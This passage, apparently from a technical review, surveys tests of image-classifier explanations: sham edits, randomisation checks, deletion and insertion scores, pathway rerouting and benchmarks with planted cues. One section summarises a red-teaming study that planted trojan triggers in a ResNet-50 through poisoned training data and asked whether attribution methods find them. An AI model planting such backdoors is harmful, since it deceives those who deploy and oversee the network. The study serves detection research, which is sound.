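They also compared their score with heatmap methods at predicting whether an edit would change the label. For the two biased cat-and-dog networks, the score was 84% and 82% accurate, while no heatmap method exceeded 68%. But the score had an advantage because it is computed from the classifier's outputs during the same edit whose result it predicts, while the heatmap methods relied on how much the map changed.

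### When the edit changes something else

Editing an image with a text instruction can change features other than the intended one. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* shows two failed attempts to change the brightness of the background without changing the fur. In one, the animal changed more than the background. In the other, the background changed correctly, but the editor replaced the animal. The researchers switched to a simple program that darkens or brightens pixels near the edge of the picture. The unbiased network still classified some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, and the researchers suspect that the program had altered the animals too.

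A difference map, which subtracts the original image from the edited one pixel by pixel, shows the more obvious editing failures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) prints one beside each pair of images. If an edit adds a smile, most of the difference should be around the mouth. However, the size of a difference doesn't measure its influence on the classifier, and a diffusion editor may leave faint differences everywhere. The map also can't show whether a change around the mouth added lipstick along with the smile.

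Separate classifiers can help check whether an edit changed the intended property and left others alone. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, runs a classifier with several outputs on the original and the edit, and reports that only the targeted attribute crosses its decision boundary. Another attribute's predicted probability could still rise from 10% to 45% without crossing, so reporting the change in every output is more informative. The checking classifier should also be trained on different data from the classifier under study, or it may rely on the same shortcut.

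The same check helps to detect adversarial edits. If an edit flips the label to "smiling" but barely changes the output of an independent smile detector, it probably exploits a weakness of the first classifier. Adversarial patterns sometimes fool several networks, so a person should look at the picture as well. Editors that never receive the classifier's gradient, such as the one Penzel and Denzler used, cannot optimise against the classifier, so the check matters most for methods that do use the gradient. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for a separate robust classifier by pruning the gradient and restricting it to a region chosen by an attribution method.

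Sometimes the generator can't produce the combination an experiment requires. *CoCoG-2* (2024) describes an earlier generator that was supposed to add animals to a picture associated with baby toys. The two concepts conflicted, and no real animals appeared until someone lowered the value for toys by hand. A failed edit like this usually leaves the class score nearly unchanged, so an analyst who doesn't check the pictures will record the concept as having no effect. It is better to exclude such edits and report how many there were. The strength of each edit also needs checking. In the fur experiment, some animals darkened much earlier than others as the setting changed, so the measured brightness of the fur would be a better horizontal axis than the setting.

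The generator may also add things that usually accompany the concept. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model asked for bicycles may add cars if the two often appear together in its training data. The classifier's response to the cars then counts as an effect of bicycles, which is the confounding that the edit was meant to remove. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch concepts on and off while "respecting feature correlations". This should make the pictures more plausible, but it makes it harder to change one property at a time.

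*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) avoids using a generator by replacing cells in an image's feature maps with cells from an image of another class until the prediction changes. Every cell comes from a real photograph, so no generator can add its own associations. However, the method replaces everything in a cell, so it can't change a wing's colour without also changing its texture, and the resulting mixture of activations may be one that no image produces.

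### The sham edit

A sham edit runs the image through the same editor without changing the concept. Like the controls for pasted backgrounds, it measures how much of an effect comes from the processing. Suppose the "waterbird" score is 5 on the original image, 4.4 after a sham edit and 3 after an edit that removes the water. Removing the water lowers the score by 2, but the sham edit lowers it by 0.6, so the effect attributed to the water is 1.4. This subtraction assumes that the processing has the same effect in both edits.

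*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this control to a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers told an image editor to preserve the content of 500 images, then compared these sham edits with edits of the same images that removed an object. They measured the shift in the model's answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the sham edits shifted the answers by 0.079 on average, and removing an object added 0.060. In the other answering mode, the sham edits shifted the answers by 0.035, and removing an object added 0.061.

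The researchers conclude that editing artefacts alone don't explain the shifts, and the differences are statistically clear. But the sham shift is more than half of the total in the first case and over a third in the second. Some of the sham shift may come from random variation in the written reasoning rather than from the editor. Either way, reporting only the raw shift would have greatly overstated the object's effect.

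The sham has to match the real edit closely. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* makes a separate control for each generator, because each one leaves different traces. An editor told to preserve everything may still change fewer pixels than one told to remove an object. *What Generation Knows* (2026) deals with this by matching the place and the amount of change:

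1. It finds the edited region by taking the quarter of the changed pixels that differ most from the original, and enlarges it slightly.
2. Within that region, it applies several alterations that don't move, reshape, add or remove anything, and scales each one to the same average pixel change as the real edit.
3. From the valid results, it keeps the one that looks most like the original according to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity.

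If the real edit changes the class score far more than this control does, neither the location nor the amount of pixel change can explain the difference. The control is harder to use when the feature being tested is a colour or brightness, because an edit that leaves every shape in place may still change that feature.

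## Testing whether the highlighted regions drive the output

A heatmap ranks every part of an image by its importance to the prediction, but even a well-controlled edit tests only a small part of that ranking, so the finished map needs separate tests. The first, which takes the least computation, checks whether the map depends on the trained network at all. If it does, the analyst removes and restores pixels in order of their ranking, then repeats this with other replacement values. Finally, the analyst examines the network's internals to check whether it arrives at its prediction for the altered images in the same way as for the original.

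### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output down, and redraws the map after each layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if the map still outlines a bird, the outline must come from the image, as it would with an edge detector. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) summarise the finding that heatmap methods can be insensitive to a network's weights or to its training labels.

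A map can pass a test of whether it depends on the classifier's weights and still be wrong. For example, multiplying every value in an accurate map by −1 produces a map that depends on the weights just as much but ranks the least important pixels first.

Grad-CAM can pass a randomisation test almost automatically when the test randomises the last convolutional stage, because Grad-CAM builds its map from that stage's feature maps. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd in photographs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a very similar one to recognise hand signs. Both studies randomised the last convolutional stage and the classification layers, and the Grad-CAM maps collapsed to an almost uniform field. Randomising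 only the classification layers would have been a harder test, because the feature maps would still respond to hands or leaves.

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a method fails the test by producing similar maps for a trained network and a randomised one. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its value, which gives zero for every black pixel whatever the weights are. If the image shows a bright bird on a black background, both maps will have the bird's outline, although the values inside it may be completely different. Displaying absolute values can also hide a change. If the trained network's map has the values 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the randomised network's map has −2, 2, 0 and 0, the maps are opposites but their absolute values are identical. It is therefore better to compare signed values, on images without large black areas, before rejecting a method.

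### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests, which Elisha and colleagues ran on the ConEx maps, remove or restore pixels in the order of the map and record the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image. For a map that ranks N regions, the results are

deletion = (1/N) × Σ f(image without the top k regions),

insertion = (1/N) × Σ f(blank image with the top k regions restored),

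where f is the probability of the class and k runs from 1 to N. Each average approximates the area under a curve of probability against the share of the image removed or restored. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Take an image with five regions: the bird's head, its body, a lake, a branch and the sky. Suppose that a blank image gets a "waterbird" probability of 0.1, the head adds 0.4, the body and the lake add 0.2 each, and the branch and the sky add nothing. The table compares a map that ranks the regions correctly with a random ranking, averaged over all possible orders:

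| Step | Correct map, deletion | Correct map, insertion | Random, deletion | Random, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of steps 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The deletion area of 0.22 is hard to interpret without the random ranking's 0.42 for comparison, because removing pixels in any order eventually lowers the probability.

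In this example the two tests always agree, because each region adds the same amount whatever else is visible. They can disagree when evidence is redundant, as with the classifier that needs to see only one of a dog's eyes. Suppose an image of the dog has five regions, and a map ranks the left eye first and the right eye last. On insertion, the output is 1 from the first step, when the left eye appears, so the area is a perfect 1, compared with 0.8 for a random ranking. On deletion, the output stays at 1 until the right eye is removed at the last step, so the area is 0.8. That is worse than the 0.6 for a random ranking, because a lower area is better on deletion.

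A random ranking is a weak control for photographs, which usually have the subject in the middle. Danese and colleagues added a control map that is brightest at the centre of every image. It uses neither the network nor the content of the picture. They tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, along with three methods that look for influential regions by changing pixels:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
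|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 |
| Centred | 0.194 | 0.576 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 |
| MoXI | 0.315 | 0.564 |
| h-Shap | 0.332 | 0.513 |

The centred map beat MoXI and h-Shap on both tests. The random map had the lowest deletion and insertion areas in the table, so a study could have presented it as the best map by reporting only deletion, or as the worst by reporting only insertion.

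Step size matters for small features. An image 8,192 pixels wide has about 67 million pixels, so a step of 1% removes 671,000 of them. A lesion of 64 by 64 pixels has only 4,096, so the first step removes it whether the map ranks it first or elsewhere in the top 1%. Danese and colleagues therefore use very small steps at the start and larger ones later.

### Hand signs and leaves

The sign-language and plant-disease studies ran both tests on 200 images each. They have two authors in common, their networks have almost the same design, and they compare the same two methods, Grad-CAM and a variant called Grad-CAM++. The results were nevertheless very different:

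| | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, deletion | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs, insertion | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Leaves, deletion | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.225 |
| Leaves, insertion | 0.925 to 0.932 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, both maps clearly beat the random ranking. For leaves, both did worse than the random ranking on deletion and only slightly better on insertion. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to a leaf filling most of the frame and having evidence all over it, so the network can still recognise the disease without the highlighted area. The example of the dog's eyes shows that redundancy can produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it did so here.

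The random rankings suggest another explanation, which is that the deletion test used a different fill, though both reports mention only a blurred baseline. Deleting a random 70% of the pixels gives the same kind of picture as restoring a random 30%. If both tests use the same fill and many small steps, a random ranking must therefore get almost the same area on both, whatever the network. For leaves, however, the areas were 0.225 and 0.902.

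If the random ranking scattered deleted pixels over the entire leaf, deleting them may have worked like adding noise to the whole picture, while Grad-CAM removed one compact area and left the rest clean. This may explain why the random ranking did well on deletion, because Mandal and colleagues found in a separate experiment that noise reduced their network's accuracy much more than blur did. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to the fourth of five levels of blur, but fell to 67% at the third level of noise and 20% at the fifth. A fairer control would remove equally compact areas, for example by using the map of a different image.

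Mandal and colleagues regard insertion as the more informative test for leaves. They may be right, but a result is more convincing when researchers choose the deciding test in advance. Their other supporting measure multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect score, so this measure favours broad maps. It therefore can't show whether Grad-CAM's broad maps of the hands (an average loss of 54%) are more faithful than Grad-CAM++'s tighter ones (97%).

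### Images unlike the training data

Deletion tests share two problems with occlusion. Half of the image is missing halfway through the test, so the probability may fall because of the damage itself, and the result depends on the replacement value.

The shape of the removed area can also carry information, as the jaguar-shaped holes did. If an accurate map follows the outline of a waterbird, the network may keep predicting "waterbird" from the bird-shaped hole, so the deletion test penalises the map for being accurate. In the insertion test, the restored pixels have the same outline, so the map may score well because of their shape even when their content contributes little. Cutting the same shape out of a plain grey image or an unrelated photograph can test for this. If the probability of "waterbird" is nearly as high, the shape is responsible for the prediction.

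One remedy is to train a new network on the damaged images. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, does this after removing the highest-ranked pixels, then measures how far accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues report that several heatmap methods came close to random rankings on ROAR. Retraining makes the damaged images familiar to the network, but comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires training 20 new networks. It also tests whether a new network can manage without the removed pixels, rather than whether the original network relied on them. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their eyes, and a map correctly highlights them. With the eyes removed, a new network can learn to use the ears and be just as accurate, so the correct map will appear to have failed. Retraining can even make the problem of shape worse. If the maps for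 cats are round and those for dogs are long, the new network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the holes.

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the removed area harder to detect. This takes much less computation than retraining. However, like inpainting, it may fill a gap in a lake with more water.

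Matched replacement, such as putting the same waterbird on land, leaves no hole in the image. But it requires suitable pairs of images and tests one feature at a time instead of the whole ranking. It therefore works best as a final check on the region that a map ranks highest, with another region of the same size as a control.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the method of removing patches matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one, and compared seven heatmap methods on 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. The first two filled the patch with black or white, using values ten standard deviations below or above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The third filled it with the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention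 masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation.

The table gives deletion areas for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with the gradients for a class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the feature map.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
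|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage was 0.176. The same maps of the same network look useless or informative depending on how the patches are removed. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to fixed fills in general, but their results show it only for black. They also stress that the order of the two best methods changes with the fill. The differences between those two methods are well within the confidence intervals, so the comparison with random is the stronger finding.

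They prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, although separation alone doesn't prove that a test is right.

Another choice is whether a map explains one class or the prediction in general. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each, and much of its advantage came from targeting a specific class. To compare the methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking and worse than the 0.407 of a simple map of the last layer's attention.

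How the maps looked did not predict these results well. Every class-specific method highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, yet the methods' scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout produced noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion, although their overall scores were almost the same.

### The same prediction by a different route

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the network's output. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that an altered image can produce the original prediction through internal features that contributed little when the network processed the original image. They call this pathway rerouting.

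To provoke it, they designed a method that does nothing except maximise insertion. Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches for five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. For each mask it minimises

−(class score of the masked image) + β × |area kept − area allowed|,

where β sets the penalty for keeping the wrong amount. Each mask must include the smaller ones, so the average of all five gives a single ranking of the pixels. The resulting maps had the highest insertion areas of any method in the study, but they consisted of scattered fragments. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected piece contained on average only 2.4% of the highlighted pixels.

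To find out whether the altered images still depended on the original features, Zhang and McMillan used the following procedure:

1. On the original image, find the feature map in the last convolutional block whose removal lowers the probability of the class most. Set it to zero, then find the next one, and continue until the probability is at most half its original value.
2. Run the insertion test with the network intact and record the area A.
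3. Run it again with the selected feature maps at zero throughout and record the area A₀.
4. Calculate ρ = A₀/A.

If the insertion area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, ρ is 0.4. By construction, the original image keeps at most half of its probability without these feature maps. If the classifier uses the same features for the altered images as for the original, ρ should therefore be near or below 0.5. A value near 1 means that its output for the altered images hardly depends on these maps.

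The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet images per network. The last two rows belong to the correction that Zhang and McMillan propose. In each cell, the first number is for VGG16 and the second for ResNet-50:

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453; 0.563 | 0.102; 0.139 | 0.388; 0.433 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.473; 0.516 | 0.130; 0.149 | 0.368; 0.408 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729; 0.849 | 0.185; 0.207 | 0.793; 0.822 |
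| EQO with value matching | 0.512; 0.590 | 0.117; 0.121 | 0.360; 0.422 |
| EQO with inactivated binary matching | 0.566; 0.626 | 0.081; 0.093 | 0.423; 0.458 |

Unconstrained EQO kept 79% and 82% of its insertion area when the feature maps behind the original prediction were set to zero, while no other method in the study kept more than 46%. Zeroing the same number of random feature maps in VGG16 left ρ at about 0.99 or higher for every method, so the losses come from which feature maps are zeroed, not how many. EQO also had the highest ρ in all nine combinations of three VGG16 layers and three stopping points.

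A high ρ could have another cause, though, because ρ is calculated from probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the predicted class leads by 2 points of class score on the original image, which gives it a probability of 88%. If removing the feature maps reduces that lead by 2.5 points, the probability falls to 38%. If the lead on an optimised image is 8 points, the same reduction leaves the probability above 99%. The optimised image's ρ would be close to 1 even though its lead depends on those feature maps exactly as much as the original's does. EQO maximises the class score, so its images may well have unusually large leads. Repeating the calculation with class scores would show how much of the effect remains.

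A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on an all-black picture, targeting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict for it. The masks mixed the black with another uniform colour, so the only pattern in the image came from the mask. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of the trials and VGG16 in 94.7%. This is an extreme case of the problem with bird-shaped holes. Unconstrained EQO can evidently produce a chosen prediction from an empty image, so its high insertion area on a real photograph is weak evidence about what the network used there.

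The correction, ClipGrad, limits how EQO can change activations during its search. At every step, the gradient shows how each activation should change to raise the class score. Value matching, the strictest version, blocks any change that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. If an activation was 2 originally and is now 3, the search can lower it but not raise it. Inactivated binary matching blocks only increases to activations that were zero or negative on the original image, so it leaves the search more freedom and gets higher insertion areas. On black pictures, both versions produced the requested class in at most 0.1% of trials with these two networks.

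No single diagnostic was reliable in every case. A third version of ClipGrad had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, close to ordinary methods, but still produced 95.2% of the requested classes from a black picture. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan removed patch tokens instead of feature maps. Unconstrained EQO then had a ratio of 0.453, slightly below those of two established methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). The black-picture test still distinguished the two versions of EQO, which produced 99.5% of the requested classes without the correction and 0.1% with value matching. Zhang and McMillan also compared the direction of the activations with the original, but integrated gradients did worse than EQO on that measure despite having an ordinary ρ.

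On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, value matching lowered ρ from 0.865 to 0.492 but scored worse than Grad-CAM on insertion area (0.513 versus 0.588). Computing the ratio also involves zeroing feature maps, which can create unnatural internal states, a common problem with ablation. Replacing the maps with their mean sometimes gave ratios above 1. Zhang and McMillan did not try activation patching from a matched image, which would be a natural next step.

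### Methods trained on the test

Rerouting matters most for methods that train directly on deletion and insertion scores. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the maps for a fixed classifier, minimising the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the strict ranking with a soft one in which a region can be partly removed.

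On ImageNet with a vision transformer, their maps had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. Three further optimisation steps on the image being explained improved the areas to 0.121 and 0.649. TIS, the strongest competitor, had 0.142 and 0.638. These results show that the training achieved its aim, but comparing methods on the training objective favours the one trained on it.

Schinagl and colleagues anticipated that the second network might exploit weaknesses of the classifier. During training they rank the cells of a coarse grid instead of single pixels, vary the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions should make it harder to produce a misleading pattern. Extremal perturbation's ρ is as low as Grad-CAM's, which also suggests that optimising a mask doesn't always cause rerouting. The extra steps on each image are more suspect because they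 resemble EQO's search more closely.

They acknowledge that both areas are only proxies for explanation quality, and they report that ROAD and a comparison with object outlines confirm their method's advantage. Neither check involves inspecting the classifier's internal features. Unconstrained EQO's poor deletion areas were at least a warning sign, but a method trained on both tests can do well on both without showing any such sign.

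SEAMS, the method Trędowicz and colleagues use to find sufficient pixels, can limit rerouting by searching for a mask that preserves the class token's whole vector instead of one probability. An altered image then has to reproduce much more of the network's original state, although earlier layers could still arrive at that state differently. Convincing evidence for any method's maps has to come from a test that was not used to make them, such as matched replacement or the removal of the original feature maps.

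## Testing the method on models whose cues are known

When a map and a deletion test disagree about an ordinary network, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody has an independent list of the features the network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing methods on networks they have built to use known cues. If a method misses one of those cues, or identifies a cue the network doesn't use, it can't be trusted on networks whose cues are unknown.

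### Planting a cue

The captions, letters and coloured blocks in several of the experiments described above were planted cues. A full test has four steps:

1. Add a cue to the training images that has nothing to do with the task, and make it match the class label with a chosen probability.
2. Train networks at several probabilities, including one at which the cue carries no information.
3. Check from each network's behaviour whether it relies on the cue.
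4. Run the explanation method on all the networks, and count how often it reports the cue in those that use it and in those that don't.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give a good example of the first three steps. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. The cue was a coloured square in the top left corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and a control set had no cue. At the 95% setting, a network that used only the square would be 95% accurate on test images with the same correlation but, because there are ten classes, only 10% accurate on images with random squares. A network that used only the clothing would do equally well on both.

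They also tested each network on the clothing alone and on the cue alone, with the rest of the image set to the mean colour. A ResNet-18 did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone at every setting, even when the square had matched the label only half the time. When the cue was a background or tint that had matched half the time, the network relied mostly on the clothing. Planting a cue therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. A map that ignored one of these weak backgrounds could well be right, but a tester who skipped the third step would count it as a failure.

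### Birds with removable parts

A planted cue tests whether a method finds one feature, while *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests the order in which a method ranks several. The dataset contains 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program that draws the birds can redraw one without its beak, so removing the beak leaves no hole in the picture. The training set includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts, so birds without beaks are not new to the network.

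For each test image, the researchers removed one part at a time and recorded how much the class score fell. They then compared the ranking of the parts by these drops with the map's ranking. The published score is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average rank correlation, so an uninformative map gets 0.5. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on a ResNet-50 corresponds to an r of only 0.10.

The same researchers applied the idea to photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided ImageNet pictures into 16 patches and blanked out one at a time. Before the test, they fine-tuned each network on images of which half had one random patch blanked out. This makes the blank patch familiar, and because its position is random, it can't give away the class. The table shows r for both benchmarks:

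| Method | Birds, VGG16 | Birds, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| BagNet (a network with built-in maps) | | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Most of these correlations are low. The best general-purpose method on photographs, a version of integrated gradients with a different baseline, reached 0.255. Grad-CAM's result on the birds depends mainly on the network, since it got 0.50 on VGG16 and 0.10 on ResNet-50. BagNet did much better, but it classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence. Blanking out a patch therefore removes roughly what the map credits to it, so the high score reflects the network's design as much as the quality of the map.

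The photograph benchmark also shows that two reasonable tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Taking absolute values lowered integrated gradients' score from 0.196 to 0.111, but raised it from 0.162 to 0.264 in an ordinary deletion test. When only one patch is missing, the sign matters because a patch that counts against the class should rank last, not first. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the size of the attribution matters more once most of the image is removed.

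Fine-tuning seems to have solved much of the problem with replacement values. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned and tested with noise or blur instead of a blank patch (the rank correlations with the original ranking were 0.99 and 0.96). Fine-tuning has the drawback of changing the network under test, but the new network remains similar to the original. The fine-tuned ResNet-50's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG16.

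Both benchmarks remove one thing at a time. If a classifier needs only one of a dog's eyes, removing either eye alone won't change its prediction, so the benchmarks would penalise a correct map of that classifier. Their scores are also several years old and don't cover recent methods such as ConEx and SEAMS. The benchmarks are more useful as designs to repeat than as a current ranking.

### Trojans and unsuspected shortcuts

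A trojan is a planted cue that makes a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training data. Four were stickers, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, applied to the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photographs, for which the researchers changed only the labels. The stickers worked on 92% to 98% of new images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the ordinary objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

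The researchers then gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a sticker, and measured how well each method's map matched the sticker's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. An edge detector may do well here because a sticker can have sharper outlines than the photograph around it. But the task was easier than a real search, because the methods were given images already known to contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues had more success with methods that generate trigger images from scratch, though they say these leave much room for improvement.

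In practice, the user often has no particular cue in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue and tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, concept scores and lists of influential training images. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially when the cue was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes wrongly suggested that a network relied on a cue.

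False alarms matter more when few networks use a cue. Suppose a method reports the cue in 90% of the networks that use it and in 30% of those that don't. If 10 networks out of 100 use the cue, the method raises 9 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so a quarter of its alarms are right. A tester who tried it only on networks that use the cue would report a success rate of 90%.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It scores how well explanations separate networks that use a cue from networks that don't. The two conclusions can both be right, because a measurable difference between two sets of maps may be too subtle for a person to notice when looking at only one set. The person needs a second network for comparison to use the difference.

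### Comparing three networks

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, supplies that comparison. It suits a user who suspects that a network relies on a property such as gender, but doesn't know where in the image the network finds it. In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA faces. The method needs three networks:

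- the network under test, which was trained on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, and 25 people from each of the other two groups
- a reference network for the same task, trained on roughly balanced data
- a network that predicts gender.

For each network, OSCAR draws a map of every test image, divides the maps into the same regions and ranks the regions by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all images. The main result is a partial correlation, which measures the agreement between the test network and the gender network that the reference network doesn't explain:

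(r(TG) − r(TR) × r(GR)) / √[(1 − r(TR)²) × (1 − r(GR)²)],

where T is the test network, G the gender network, R the reference, and each r a correlation between two of the rankings. If r(TG) is 0.7 and the other two are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

For strongly biased networks, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. As the researchers added more people who broke the pattern to the training data, up to 40% of it, accuracy on the worst group rose and the partial correlation fell. A probe could not have shown this change, because it predicted gender from the hair network's features almost as well when the training data were balanced (0.972) as when they were strongly biased (0.982), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

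For the X-rays, the ResNet-50's partial correlation fell towards zero, as one would hope when the shortcut disappears, but for faces it became negative. Achara and colleagues think the network had begun to avoid a cue confined to a few regions. They may be right, but then an unbiased network will not always score zero, and a user would need to know the normal range before treating a value as a sign of bias.

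A high correlation can also arise without a shortcut, since two networks may look at the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, but one experiment comes closer to an intervention. They reweighted the cells of the last feature maps, to reduce the influence of regions linked to gender or sex and increase that of regions linked to the task. As a control, they moved the same weights to other places. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with the standard deviation over ten shuffles in the last column:

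| Images and network | Unchanged | Reweighted | Weights moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% ± 19.8 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% ± 10.9 |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% ± 15.0 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% ± 11.5 |

Only the first row is convincing. It shows that the places OSCAR identified matter to that network, although the strongest weights can reverse a cell's contribution instead of reducing it. The cells may also carry information from elsewhere in the image, as Wang and Lu found for late layers. OSCAR also assumes roughly aligned images, so it would be hard to use on birds photographed from many angles.

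### Training a network to have better maps

Dembinsky and colleagues planted their cues to test whether retraining a network until its map looks right fixes a shortcut that the map revealed. They compared two ways of using an outline of the clothing during training. The first adds a penalty that pushes the network's gradient map onto the clothing. The second changes the training images, for example by adding copies in which everything except the clothing has the mean colour.

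Penalising the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and had less effect on the maps. It worked best for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the rest of the image is removed.

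These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each training method by its accuracy on the same random-cue images. Their test on the clothing alone also favours the networks trained on such pictures. The two approaches still differ enough to show that a map can move onto the object while the features the network uses barely change.

One network was trained with both kinds of guidance on images where a square matched the label 95% of the time. Compared with the unguided network, it was more accurate on random cues, relied more on the clothing and had maps that marked the clothing more. Yet its maps scored lower for faithfulness on a perturbation test. The researchers think that training had changed the maps more than it had changed the network's behaviour. The unguided network was biased towards the square, so its maps could score well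 by marking the square, even though this would look wrong to a person.

### What an attribution leaves open

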